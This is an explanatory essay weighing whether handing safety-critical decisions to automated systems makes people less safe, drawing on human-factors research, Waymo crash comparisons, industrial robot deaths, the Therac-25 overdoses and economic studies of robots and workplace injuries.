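# Does Handing Safety-Critical Decisions to Autonomous Systems Make People Less Safe?

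## What does it mean to hand a safety-critical decision to a machine?

Automation is the use of machines for work that people used to do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, adds that the device must accomplish the function independently. Most such work does little damage when it goes wrong, but some of it involves decisions that can kill, such as when a car brakes, how much of a drug a patient gets, or whether a press closes while someone's hand is under it. Machines now make or shape decisions like these in factories, aircraft, cars and hospitals, and people disagree about whether this has made anyone safer. Critics argue that people hand the decisions over because it is convenient, then stop checking, lose the skill to step in, and get hurt when the machine fails. Defenders answer that people were already making deadly mistakes and that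 machines make fewer.

### The basic terms

A *safety-critical decision* is one that can kill or seriously injure someone if it is wrong or late, such as whether to brake for a child in the road. An *autonomous system* is a machine, such as a driverless taxi, that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. *Delegation* means giving a machine a decision that a person used to make, whether or not anyone still supervises it. Most people have delegated the choice of a route to Google Maps, the opening example in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017). A mistake there usually delays them by a few minutes.

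Under *partial automation*, a machine does the routine work, but a person must watch it and step in when it fails. Many new cars, for example, keep their lane and their distance from other cars while the driver watches the road. A *takeover* is the moment when the driver takes back the wheel, such as when snow covers the lane markings. An *interlock* stops a machine when someone opens a guard or enters the machine's space, without needing a person to watch it. The switch that cuts the power when a microwave oven's door opens is an interlock.

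Other terms describe what may happen to the person. *Automation complacency* is checking a machine too little because it usually works, as when a driver stops looking over their shoulder because the blind-spot light has always been right. *Automation bias* is acting on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, despite other available evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The two overlap. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews earlier experiments in which most people who accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis had not checked it. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice, as when people get worse at remembering phone numbers because their phones store them.

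### What the machine takes over, and who has the last word

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. When a car approaches a pedestrian, for example, a camera picks up a shape. Software classifies the shape as a person and estimates that the car will reach her in two seconds. It chooses braking over steering, then applies the brakes. Designers can automate each stage separately, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic. A beeping parking sensor gathers information and does some of the analysis, and the driver does the rest.

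Manzey and colleagues built three computer aids along these lines. Their participants, 56 engineering students, looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves leaked and sensors broke. One aid diagnosed the fault and left the response to the student. Another also listed the necessary actions, which the student then carried out. The most automated aid carried out the plan itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. An older experiment they describe went further by having the machine act unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. If the operator is not paying attention, a machine that needs confirmation does nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed goes ahead.

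A machine can advise, act under supervision, or act alone. When it advises, a person still decides. Supervision takes two forms, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, gives the usual definitions. A person "in the loop" must give positive input before the system acts, while a person "on the loop" oversees a system that is already acting. A machine acts alone when no person has the job of intervening. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* makes a similar distinction between "Level 2" assistance, which requires the driver to stay fully engaged at all times, and automated driving systems, which are meant to do the whole driving task within set conditions.

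A person can have the formal right to approve a system's decisions and still have very little control over it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) grades decision authority at 0 if the human decides, 0.5 if the human approves and 1 if the system decides. It also grades how hard the system is to override and how slowly people detect its failures, then takes the highest of the three grades as the degree of automation. Averaging the grades would understate how automated a system is when its supervisor approves every action but learns of a mistake an hour too late. Taking the highest grade classes that system as highly automated, which seems right for safety purposes.

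### The erosion argument

The worry is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants where an operator minds an automatic controller and takes over in abnormal conditions. Designers who think the operator unreliable try to remove him, she observed, and then leave him whatever they could not work out how to automate, emergencies included. In premises, the argument runs:

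1. People hand a decision to a machine because it is convenient, and the better the machine works, the more they rely on it.
2. People who rely on a machine check it less.
3. They also practise the task less, and their skill fades.
4. Every machine sometimes fails or meets a case that its designers did not foresee.
5. At that moment safety depends on a person who is now inattentive and out of practice.
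6. So delegation makes people less safe.

Bainbridge gave reasons for the middle steps. Even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An operator who was once experienced may no longer be after a long time spent monitoring. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which operators on manual plants would get by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Taking over also requires more skill than average, because it usually means that something is wrong.

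*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same case about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Users approve one request after another until they stop reading what they approve. The paper's phrase for this is "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that draws on other people's findings, and experiments are needed to measure how far checking and skill decline.

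Even if premises 1 to 5 are all true, the conclusion does not follow. They show that a machine's failures do more damage than they would with an alert and practised person standing by. Conclusion 6 follows only if that extra damage outweighs whatever harm the machine prevents the rest of the time, and no premise shows that it does. Bainbridge did not claim this either. She wrote that the automatic controller is there because it can do the job better than the operator, and her remedies were alarms, simulator practice and a period of hands-on control in each shift.

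### The counterargument

1. People who make safety-critical decisions make mistakes, and some of the mistakes kill.
2. For some tasks a machine does less harm than a person would, even counting the errors that no supervisor catches and the times when the machine is out of action.
3. A death counts the same whether a person or a machine caused it.
4. So delegating those tasks makes people safer, even if they become worse at the tasks themselves.

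The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which has to be shown task by task. *Can Robots Be Trusted?*, a 2015 essay in ACM Ubiquity, gives general reasons to expect premise 2 to hold, because machines can analyse more information, faster, and from more kinds of sensor. These are reasons to build a machine and measure its performance, but they do not show that any particular machine does better. Premise 3 faces a different kind of resistance. Bainbridge already remarked that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

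The same essay retells a case from a San Francisco hospital that fits both arguments. The hospital had installed software that significantly reduced the number of patients harmed by a wrong drug or dose. Then a teenager received 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic and nearly died. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse had each let the order through, which the essay attributes to their trust in a system that was so often right. This one case shows that the same system can protect patients and make staff less watchful, though not how often each happens.

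### Three claims that need separate evidence

Much of the quarrel comes from running three claims together.

One way that handing a safety-critical decision to a machine could make people less safe is that the machine might decide worse than a person. Researchers can test this by comparing the error rates of machines and people on the same task under the same conditions.

Another claim is that relying on the machine makes the person a worse backup. To test this, a researcher has to take the machine away and see how the person performs, ideally before and after a period of relying on it. The claim can be true even when the machine is excellent, and may well be most true then, because excellent machines give people the least to do. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

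The remaining claim is that nobody can recover when both fail. Whether that is true depends less on minds or software than on the physical process. Bainbridge advised shutting a plant down automatically wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air cannot be shut down, so someone or something must stabilise it. For failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A technician's clumsiness is a nuisance when a lift has stopped between floors, but the same clumsiness in a cockpit can kill everyone on board.

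### Why a list of accidents cannot settle it

Robots and automated vehicles have killed people, but a list of those deaths does not show whether delegation raised or lowered the total. That requires knowing the *exposure*, the amount of activity over which harm is counted, such as miles driven or hours worked. It also requires a *human benchmark*, the rate of harm expected from people doing the same task under the same conditions. For an automated taxi, the benchmark would be the crash rate of ordinary drivers on the same streets.

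The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made such a comparison for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, the researchers counted 64 police-reportable crashes involving the driverless cars and 900,509 police-reported crashes in human driving. These counts can't be compared directly because the Waymo cars drove almost 50 million miles, while people drove about 222 billion. Per million miles, there were roughly 1.3 crashes for the Waymo cars and 4.1 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

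As a benchmark, the researchers used human crashes in the same four cities, excluding freeways because Waymo did not drive on them during the study period. Rates based on few miles are unreliable. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but over only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, we would expect about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would have changed the result by about half.

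Official crash counts do not by themselves show how safe automated vehicles are. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it warns that its counts are not adjusted for exposure. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may also report more crashes than one that waits to hear from customers. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said that it had excluded 25% of the records it examined because the incident happened off public roads, happened under manual driving, or was not a crash. It then set aside 78% of the remainder as milder than what people typically report to police, which left about one in six of the original records. Crash lists also leave out the crashes that automation prevented.

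### A small model

Simple arithmetic shows where the two arguments differ. Suppose a person working alone makes harmful errors at rate h, a machine errs at rate m, and a supervisor catches a share c of the machine's errors before they hurt anyone. The rate of harm is then h without the machine and m(1 − c) with it. For example, if the person alone makes 10 harmful errors in 10,000 decisions, h is 0.001.

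| Who decides | m | c | Harm per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone (h = 10) | – | – | 10 |
| Poor machine, watchful supervisor | 20 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Poor machine, inattentive supervisor | 20 | 0.3 | 14 |
| Good machine, no supervision at all | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A machine that errs twice as often as a person can still be part of a much safer arrangement if someone checks its decisions. To break even with a person working alone, the supervisor must catch a share c = 1 − h/m of the machine's errors, which is half when m = 20. Premise 2 of the erosion argument matters here because c tends to fall as the machine improves. If m drops from 20 to 15 while c falls from 0.9 to 0.5, harm rises from 2 to 7.5 even though the machine makes fewer errors. Conn quotes John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, as saying that the most dangerous situation is when people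 hear that a system works 99% of the time and that they can just sit there. In the model, a 1% failure rate is 100 errors per 10,000 decisions, and the supervisor must catch nine in ten just to break even.

But harm can never exceed m, the machine's error rate, even if nobody checks its work. So if the machine errs less often than the person would, complacency alone cannot make delegation more dangerous.

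The erosion argument then has to rest on lost skill, which needs another term. Let the machine be unavailable for a share u of the time, and let an out-of-practice person err at a higher rate h′ during that share. Harm becomes

(1 − u)m(1 − c) + u·h′.

If the good machine runs unsupervised but is out of action 1% of the time, and the rusty person who takes over errs five times as often as before (h′ = 50), harm is 0.99 + 0.5, or about 1.5, still far below 10. Delegation would do more harm than it prevents only if h′ passed 900, an error rate of 9%. If the machine is out a fifth of the time, h′ only has to pass 46. The result therefore depends heavily on how often the machine hands the task back. It also depends on when, because machines tend to drop out in bad weather or strange conditions. A practised person would err more often then too, so only the errors beyond what that person would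 make count as harm from delegation.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates something close to this with an automated checker that helps staff find errors. With the best checker, the organization detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked and 21.5% when it first failed. With the weakest, it detected 86.8% and 75.0%. Yet over a long run of working and broken periods, the organization missed fewer errors with the best checker (8.8%) than with the weakest (15.0%). These figures are outputs of a model, not measurements. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill but let practice lapse because, on average, it is no longer worthwhile.

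The calculation with h and m treats every error as equally bad and ignores cases where a supervisor overrides a machine that was right. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a fuller test for failure detection that includes misses and false alarms by both person and machine, how often failures occur, and the harm or benefit of each outcome. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) summarises a result of this kind, which is that automation may be the better choice when time is critical, and a person in most other cases. The harm done by each error can change which choice is better. A machine that errs a tenth as often as a person, but kills twenty people each time where the person's error kills one, causes twice as many deaths.

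The arithmetic also does not account for failures that occur together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a favorable case in which a person catches 80% of hazards, an AI system catches 60%, and their misses are independent, so both miss only 8%. If fog blinds both the camera and the driver, they miss the same hazards and the gain shrinks or vanishes. A *shared fault*, a defect in every copy of a system, makes many machines fail at once, as when a bad update disables every phone of one model on the same morning.

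Rates per mile or per decision hold the amount of activity fixed, but automation often changes it, because people take more trips when each one takes less effort. If delegation halves the number of people hurt per 10,000 decisions from 10 to 5, and people then make 30,000 decisions instead of 10,000, the total rises from 10 to 15 even though each decision is safer. Whether that counts as a loss of safety depends on what the extra trips were worth to the people who took them.

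## How have robots killed and injured people?

### Three early deaths

The first known death caused by a robot happened at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, in January 1979. One-ton carts with mechanical arms ran along five-storey racks to fetch castings. The system had started giving wrong stock readings, so Robert Williams, a 25-year-old operator, climbed in to get the parts himself. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.*, a cart struck him from behind on the third level and crushed him. The system kept running, and half an hour passed before anyone found him.

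*Lockout* would have saved Williams. In this procedure, a worker cuts a machine's power at the source and padlocks the switch so that nobody can restart the machine while he is inside. In 1983 a jury awarded Williams's estate $10 million against Litton, the manufacturer. Litton settled and then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had let Williams into the racks without lockout and had never sent him to Litton's training. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (Levin, 1989). The cart that hit Williams seems to have been working normally. The opinion describes the machine as "malfunctioning", but the reported fault was in the stock readings.

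In July 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, jumped over the safety fence around a robot he was checking. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. He apparently switched the robot on by accident, and died when its arm pinned him against the next machine. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, his colleagues did not know the controls and did not realize they could stop the robot by opening the fence.

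The best-documented early death happened in July 1984 at an American die-casting company, which made metal parts by forcing molten metal into moulds. Researchers from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, visited a month later. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, describe a robot that took each casting out of the machine, dipped it in a tank to cool and put it into a trimming press, in a 27-step cycle lasting about a minute. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate surrounded the robot but left gaps 32 and 19 inches wide at the ends. The company had also installed a steel "safety pole" to stop the arm if it swung out of control.

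The operator was 34, had 15 years' experience, and had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course three weeks earlier. He went inside the rails with an air hose while the robot was running, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor. The back end of the robot swung around and pinned him against the safety pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next machine grew curious after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Other workers tried to move the robot with its handheld programming device but failed. The director of manufacturing was able to free him only by using a second device from another robot. He died five days later.

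Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the major factor may have been the man's own behaviour, since his trainers and fellow workers had warned him to stay out. This puts much of the blame on him, yet they also reported that the rails left two openings wide enough to walk through, and that neither he nor the managers had noticed that the pole created a place where someone could be crushed. The company later replaced the rails with a fence.

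The researchers also compared the case with four deaths in Japan, one of which matches Urada's. All five men had experience and training, went in to fix something, got past a safety measure, and died between the robot and another object. In one of the Japanese cases, a worker started a welding robot without knowing that a colleague was still within its reach. The men's experience proves little by itself. Plants ask experienced workers to deal with problems, so those workers will be over-represented among the people who get hurt doing it.

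### Recent deaths

Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, died on 7 April 2025 at Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. He was doing maintenance near a conveyor line when a motorized arm pinned him to the conveyor, according to a brief preliminary entry in *2025 Fatality Information*, a list kept by MIOSHA, the state's workplace safety agency.

Much of the other information about Adams's death comes from a lawsuit by his widow. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA* ("Robot killed a worker"), a Serbian newspaper report that relays the Detroit News, describes the court papers. The plant was refitting to build a new engine. Adams was repairing an industrial washer that a robot arm loaded and unloaded, and his two colleagues had gone on a break. One of them returned a few minutes later and found him trapped. His widow alleges that the plant lacked proper guards and safe procedures,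 and that a special key had electronically bypassed the washer's safety mechanism. She claims the bypass let Adams reach the washer while the arm beside it was not in a safe mode.

Nobody has settled who is to blame. Fives Cinetic, which supplied the washer, said the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had used safe working procedures. According to *Corporate safety mantras fail*, on the car site ClubAlfa, the plant's lawyers replied that it would not have happened if nobody had purposely defeated the safety protocols. Adams's side says there is no evidence that he used the key. According to the court papers, a worker also reported two days before the death that the robot system had moved while in test mode. If that is right, the bypass may be only part of the explanation. A judge has refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the case.

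The most detailed allegations come from the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet that campaigns on the case. Its article *One year since the death of Stellantis worker Ronald Adams Sr.* (White, 2026) reports workers' testimony that managers had circulated "cheater keys", which make an open safety gate register as closed. Workers also told the site that the signs marking lockout points were out of date because the plant had moved the equipment without changing them. If so, a repairman could follow the signs exactly and still be standing next to a live machine. No official finding confirms or refutes any of this. In July 2026, MIOSHA would say only that the case was still open, according to the site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026).

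A contractor in his forties died in South Korea in September 2026, four days after a robot crushed his upper body at a food plant in Goseong. Seol (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, a report for the news site iNews24, writes that the robot, which stacks products on pallets, developed a fault during a test. Staff stopped it, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave the area. They then restarted it without noticing that the contractor was still inside, tidying the products on a pallet. The police and the labour ministry are investigating.

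Michael Sherry, a 32-year-old technician at the New Zealand robotics company Scott Technology, died in April 2025 while looking for a fault in a machine that pulls the pelts off sheep carcasses. The machine was not a robot arm, but it posed the same danger. The Otago Daily Times (2026) reports that he had climbed a ladder to an electrical box mounted on the machine's carriage and was disconnecting and reconnecting wires when the carriage moved and crushed his chest against the frame. A week earlier, outside contractors had fitted a wrongly configured hydraulic valve, which the safety regulator called a major factor. Scott Technology did not know about the valve, but it pleaded guilty to failing to ensure its workers' safety because it had not started its own procedure for work on live machinery and could have put the electrical box somewhere else.

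### How many people robots have hurt

The codes that US officials use to classify workplace deaths have no separate category for robots. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) counted these deaths by searching the written descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "autonomous", "laser guided" and "driverless", then reading each match to check that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them (78%), a robot moving under its own power hit the worker. Maintenance was under way in 24. The descriptions give the kind of maintenance for 17 of those, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

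The true number of deaths is probably higher. The census removes brand names from its descriptions, and before 2011 it left little room for the descriptions, so Layne's keyword search would miss a robot that the writer called a "machine". MIOSHA's entry on Adams refers to a "motorized arm" and contains none of Layne's keywords, though the census draws on several documents for each death and may describe the case more fully. Hackaday gives a figure of at least 61 US deaths for 1992–2015, about 50% more than Layne's count over a shorter period, but does not name a source. The share of deaths during maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of Layne's period to 73% in the second, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping.

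Layne's figure works out at 1.6 deaths a year. Even if he missed four out of five deaths, the true figure would be about eight a year, which is small compared with the 5,070 people who died at work in the United States in 2024, according to a Labor Department count that White quotes. Deaths did not rise much over the 26 years, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year grew from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot has probably fallen. Nobody can work out by how much from these data, because they do not include the number of robots in American workplaces or the hours that people spent near them. One of the few early accident rates comes from Sweden, where researchers found one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, according to Sanderson and colleagues.

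Injuries are much more common than deaths, and most are minor. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the records of Ohio's state-run insurer in much the same way as Layne, with three people reading each description. They found 1,076 claims, about 85% of which were for medical care only, which in Ohio means no more than seven days off work. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58% of the claims. Another 21% were for overexertion, where the robot was involved but did not hit the worker, such as when someone strained their back loading parts for it.

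The number of robot-related compensation claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and the number for longer absences fell by 61%. If Ohio's factories were adding robots, as factories elsewhere were, claims per robot fell even faster. But if compensation claims of every kind were falling in Ohio, part of the drop has nothing to do with robots. Some of the largest users of robots may also be missing from the data, because companies that can afford it may insure themselves instead of using the state insurer.

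*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) covers severe injuries. US employers must report to OSHA, the federal safety regulator, when an accident at work puts someone in hospital or causes the loss of a limb, finger or eye. The study found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015–2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of these, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. Ohio alone averaged 54 claims a year, so severe injuries must be a small part of the total.

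### Why guards fail

A *guard* is a barrier, such as a fence, between people and a moving machine. It protects people even when no one is paying attention, as long as it has no gaps. After the 1984 death, Sanderson and colleagues recommended fences that completely enclose the robot, because ropes and rails only warn people. They added that workers will sometimes climb a fence too.

An interlock on the gate doesn't protect someone who goes over the fence, as Urada did, or through a gap. It also fails if someone uses a key that makes an open gate register as closed. And it may let the robot restart as soon as the gate shuts, even if someone is still inside.

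Lockout prevents anyone from restarting a machine while someone is inside its work area. Each person who goes in puts a personal padlock on the power switch and keeps the key. If the contractor in Goseong had done so, nobody could have restarted the robot, even if they had not checked the area carefully. Everything that can move has to be locked out, because locking out a washer does not protect a repairman from the arm that loads it. For traditional industrial robots, Layne recommends combining guarded areas with complete power shutdown and lockout whenever someone does non-routine work.

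One reason people skip lockout is that some jobs are impossible with the power off. A technician looking for an electrical fault may need live circuits, and a programmer may need to watch the arm move from close by. Sanderson and colleagues accepted that programmers sometimes have to work within a robot's reach, and advised running it at a slow speed. But a slow speed only helps people who have room to step away. The carriage that killed Sherry was moving at only about 30 centimetres a second, much slower than walking pace.

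Skipping the lockout also saves time, because a worker can often clear a jam faster than he can lock out a line and restart it. After doing this many times without injury, he has some reason to think it is safe. Coworkers had previously seen the man who died in 1984 inside the rails while the robot was running. This resembles automation complacency, although he had stopped checking where the robot would swing, not whether it was doing its job properly. Sanderson and colleagues also suggested that boredom plays a part, or that workers come to see robots as teammates. Their evidence for the teammate idea, that the man had nicknamed his robot "Robby", is thin.

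Explanations like these apply when workers make the choice themselves. If managers hand out keys that defeat the interlocks, as Dundee workers allege, the bypass is part of how the plant runs, and more training for repairmen will not fix it. Removing the need to enter the danger zone is usually better. The electrical box on Sherry's machine could have been outside the crush zone, and NIOSH wanted control panels outside the robot's reach for the same reason.

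### What did these robots decide?

The robots in these deaths mostly made no decisions. The die-casting robot, which was not an autonomous system, repeated its 27 steps whether or not anyone was in the way. When a man's chest blocked it, it kept pushing along its programmed path. These deaths are therefore mainly evidence about fences, power switches and work near moving metal, and only weak evidence about whether machines make worse decisions than people.

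In one sense, people had given up a safety-critical decision. Someone who moves castings by hand also decides, without much thought, not to swing one into a colleague. When a company gives that job to a simple robot, the robot does the lifting, but nothing makes that decision anymore. A fence is supposed to make the decision unnecessary by keeping everyone away, but it becomes necessary again when people go inside the fence for maintenance.

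These cases give the erosion argument some support. Williams died doing one of the leftover jobs that Bainbridge described, and many of the 24 people in Layne's count who died during maintenance probably did too. But the argument also depends on people becoming inattentive or unskilled because the machine does their work, and these cases show little sign of lost skill. In most of them, a physical safeguard failed, and engineers already knew how to provide a better one.

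Reports about surgical robots also need careful reading, because a surgeon controls the machine and decides where to cut. With the da Vinci system, the best-known model, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. In about 15% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient, and in about 9% an instrument had moved or operated when it should not have.

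The researchers put the rate at roughly 83 reported injuries or deaths per 100,000 operations. These reports cannot show how that compares with the rate for the same operations without a robot. A report also does not establish that the robot caused the harm, since patients die in surgery of their illness or of a surgeon's mistake. Hospitals and manufacturers do not report everything, so the count may miss some injuries and deaths. The figures show that these machines break in ways that can hurt people, but they provide almost no evidence about whether handing decisions to autonomous systems makes people less safe.

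### When software replaces the interlock

The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, gave its software a safety job that hardware used to do. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed an electron beam about a hundred times stronger, and a turntable had to put the right equipment between that beam and the patient. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive an enormous dose. The manufacturer's earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection.

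Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients in the United States and Canada received massive overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and at least three died as a result. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets and did not register the correction. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and showed "Malfunction 54", a message that the manual did not explain. She was used to harmless faults, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient should have received a radiation dose of 180 rads but may have received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later.

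The Therac-20 had the same programming error as the Therac-25, but there it blew fuses and hurt nobody because the hardware stopped the beam. The two machines offer a rare, clean comparison of the same coding mistake with and without a physical interlock. The error was shared across machines, and the manufacturer's safety analysis had left out programming errors. The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

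The operator's role in the accident fits the erosion argument better than anything in the factory cases. She had seen many false alarms, and the machine made it easy to continue after one. But even a careful operator could not have known what "Malfunction 54" meant, and supervisors can catch a machine's errors only if it gives them enough information to recognize them.

### Robots without fences

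Robots increasingly work outside fences. Some arms share a bench with workers, and mobile robots carry goods across warehouse floors where people walk. Designers can limit an arm's speed and force so that a bump does not injure anyone, or use sensors that slow or stop the robot when someone comes near. Hackaday describes a 2019 Amazon trial in which warehouse workers wore a device that alerted the robots to their presence. All these methods bring back a version of the Therac-25's problem, because without a fence, people's safety depends on a sensor and software detecting them every time. The robot then makes the safety-critical decision of whether to stop for a person.

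The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. Its two parts cover the robot itself and the complete installation. The revision adds limits on force and pressure for contact with people, which had been in a separate document, and sets more explicit requirements for how reliable safety functions such as stopping must be. It also covers cybersecurity, since an intruder who can change the software may be able to switch off the protection. It refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because an arm that can safely bump into someone is no longer safe if it is holding a knife.

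Evidence on how well this works is still limited. Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the Ohio claims as involving robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. That figure does not show that most injuries happen where people work without fences, or that newer robots are more dangerous. The claim descriptions were only one to three sentences long, and the category included assembly, material handling and welding, which are also typical jobs for ordinary industrial arms. Sanders and colleagues concluded that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual hands and feet, which makes sense because the typical severe injury from a fixed robot is a lost finger.

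Robots that work outside cages also injure people during maintenance. In one Ohio claim, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel rolled over his hand. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him to death. Lockout would have prevented both accidents, but it cannot protect a pedestrian who doesn't know a machine is coming, like the woman an Uber test car killed in 2018 or the one a driverless Cruise taxi dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023.

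## Are workplaces with more robots safer?

Accident reports do not show how many injuries robots prevent. To measure both the harm and the benefit, economists compare how injuries of every kind changed in places that gained many robots and in places that gained few.

### How economists estimate the effect

No public data show which American workplaces have robots. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts robots by country and industry, so researchers estimate each area's *robot exposure* from its mix of industries. Suppose 5% of the workers in one town make cars and 5% of the workers in another make furniture. If carmakers nationwide add 40 robots per 1,000 workers and furniture makers add one, exposure rises by 2 robots per 1,000 workers in the first town and by 0.05 in the second.

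If injuries then fall faster in the car town, robots may be the reason, but carmakers may also have replaced their old presses that year, or bought robots because injuries were rising. Researchers therefore use an *instrument*, a measure that rises and falls with American robot adoption but shouldn't depend on what happens in American factories. The usual one combines European robot adoption in each industry with the area's mix of industries in 1970, before American factories had many robots. French and Danish carmakers probably buy more robots because robots have become better or cheaper, not because of injuries in Ohio.

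This design estimates the total effect of robots on an area, including effects on people who never go near one. It cannot show whether any particular injured person worked with a robot. It also makes the strong assumption that nothing else affected the same industries in Europe and America at the same time. Carmakers own so many robots that a highly exposed area is often one that makes cars, so a worldwide slump in car sales could look like an effect of robots.

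### Fewer injuries in American factories

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to injury records that about 80,000 workplaces a year sent to OSHA between 2005 and 2011. An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure (1.34 robots per 1,000 workers) was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year, or 16% of the average. The injury rate is measured per worker, so it did not fall simply because factories employed fewer people.

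Two checks support the idea that robots caused the drop. First, the drop came from manufacturing, where the rate fell by 1.75 per 100 workers, and the researchers found no clear change in transport, shops or health care, which have few industrial robots. Second, the areas that later gained robots had not already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001.

The headline figure assumes a larger increase in robots than actually occurred. Exposure rose by only 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, which by the study's estimate prevented about 0.33 injuries per 100 workers a year. The effect across the whole economy was probably smaller, because OSHA surveyed mainly high-hazard industries and chose some plants for their injury records.

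The drop was in milder injuries, those that temporarily put someone on restricted duty or in a different job. There was no measurable change in injuries that kept people off work. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in different data, covering 33 states from 1996 to 2010. A 10% increase in robot exposure was associated with 0.9% fewer nonfatal injuries overall and 2.4% fewer restricted-duty injuries, again with no clear change in injuries that kept people off work. One would expect this split if robots mostly took over lifting and repetitive handling. It also makes the American evidence that robots prevent serious injuries weaker than the totals suggest. The study also found 2.4% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, but hospital records do not show whether an injury happened at work.

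### The extra deaths

In the same 33 states, however, 10% more robot exposure was associated with 1.3% more deaths at work. Ang and colleagues estimate that this meant about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year in 1996–2010. Using standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid injury and death, they calculate that the additional deaths offset 14% to 27% of the benefit of fewer injuries.

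Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years, fewer than the model's estimate of deaths due to robots in one average year.

The gap may be much wider than that. Ang and colleagues multiplied the rise in the annual death rate by the number of workers, got 634, and divided by 15 years to get 42. But an annual death rate times the number of workers is already a number of deaths per year. On that reading, their estimate implies 634 more deaths in 2010 alone than if robot exposure had stayed at its 1996 level. An increase that large, about a tenth of all workplace deaths, is much harder to attribute to robots. The figure of 33,000 injuries comes from the same division and would become about 498,000, so the ratio of injuries to deaths would stay the same.

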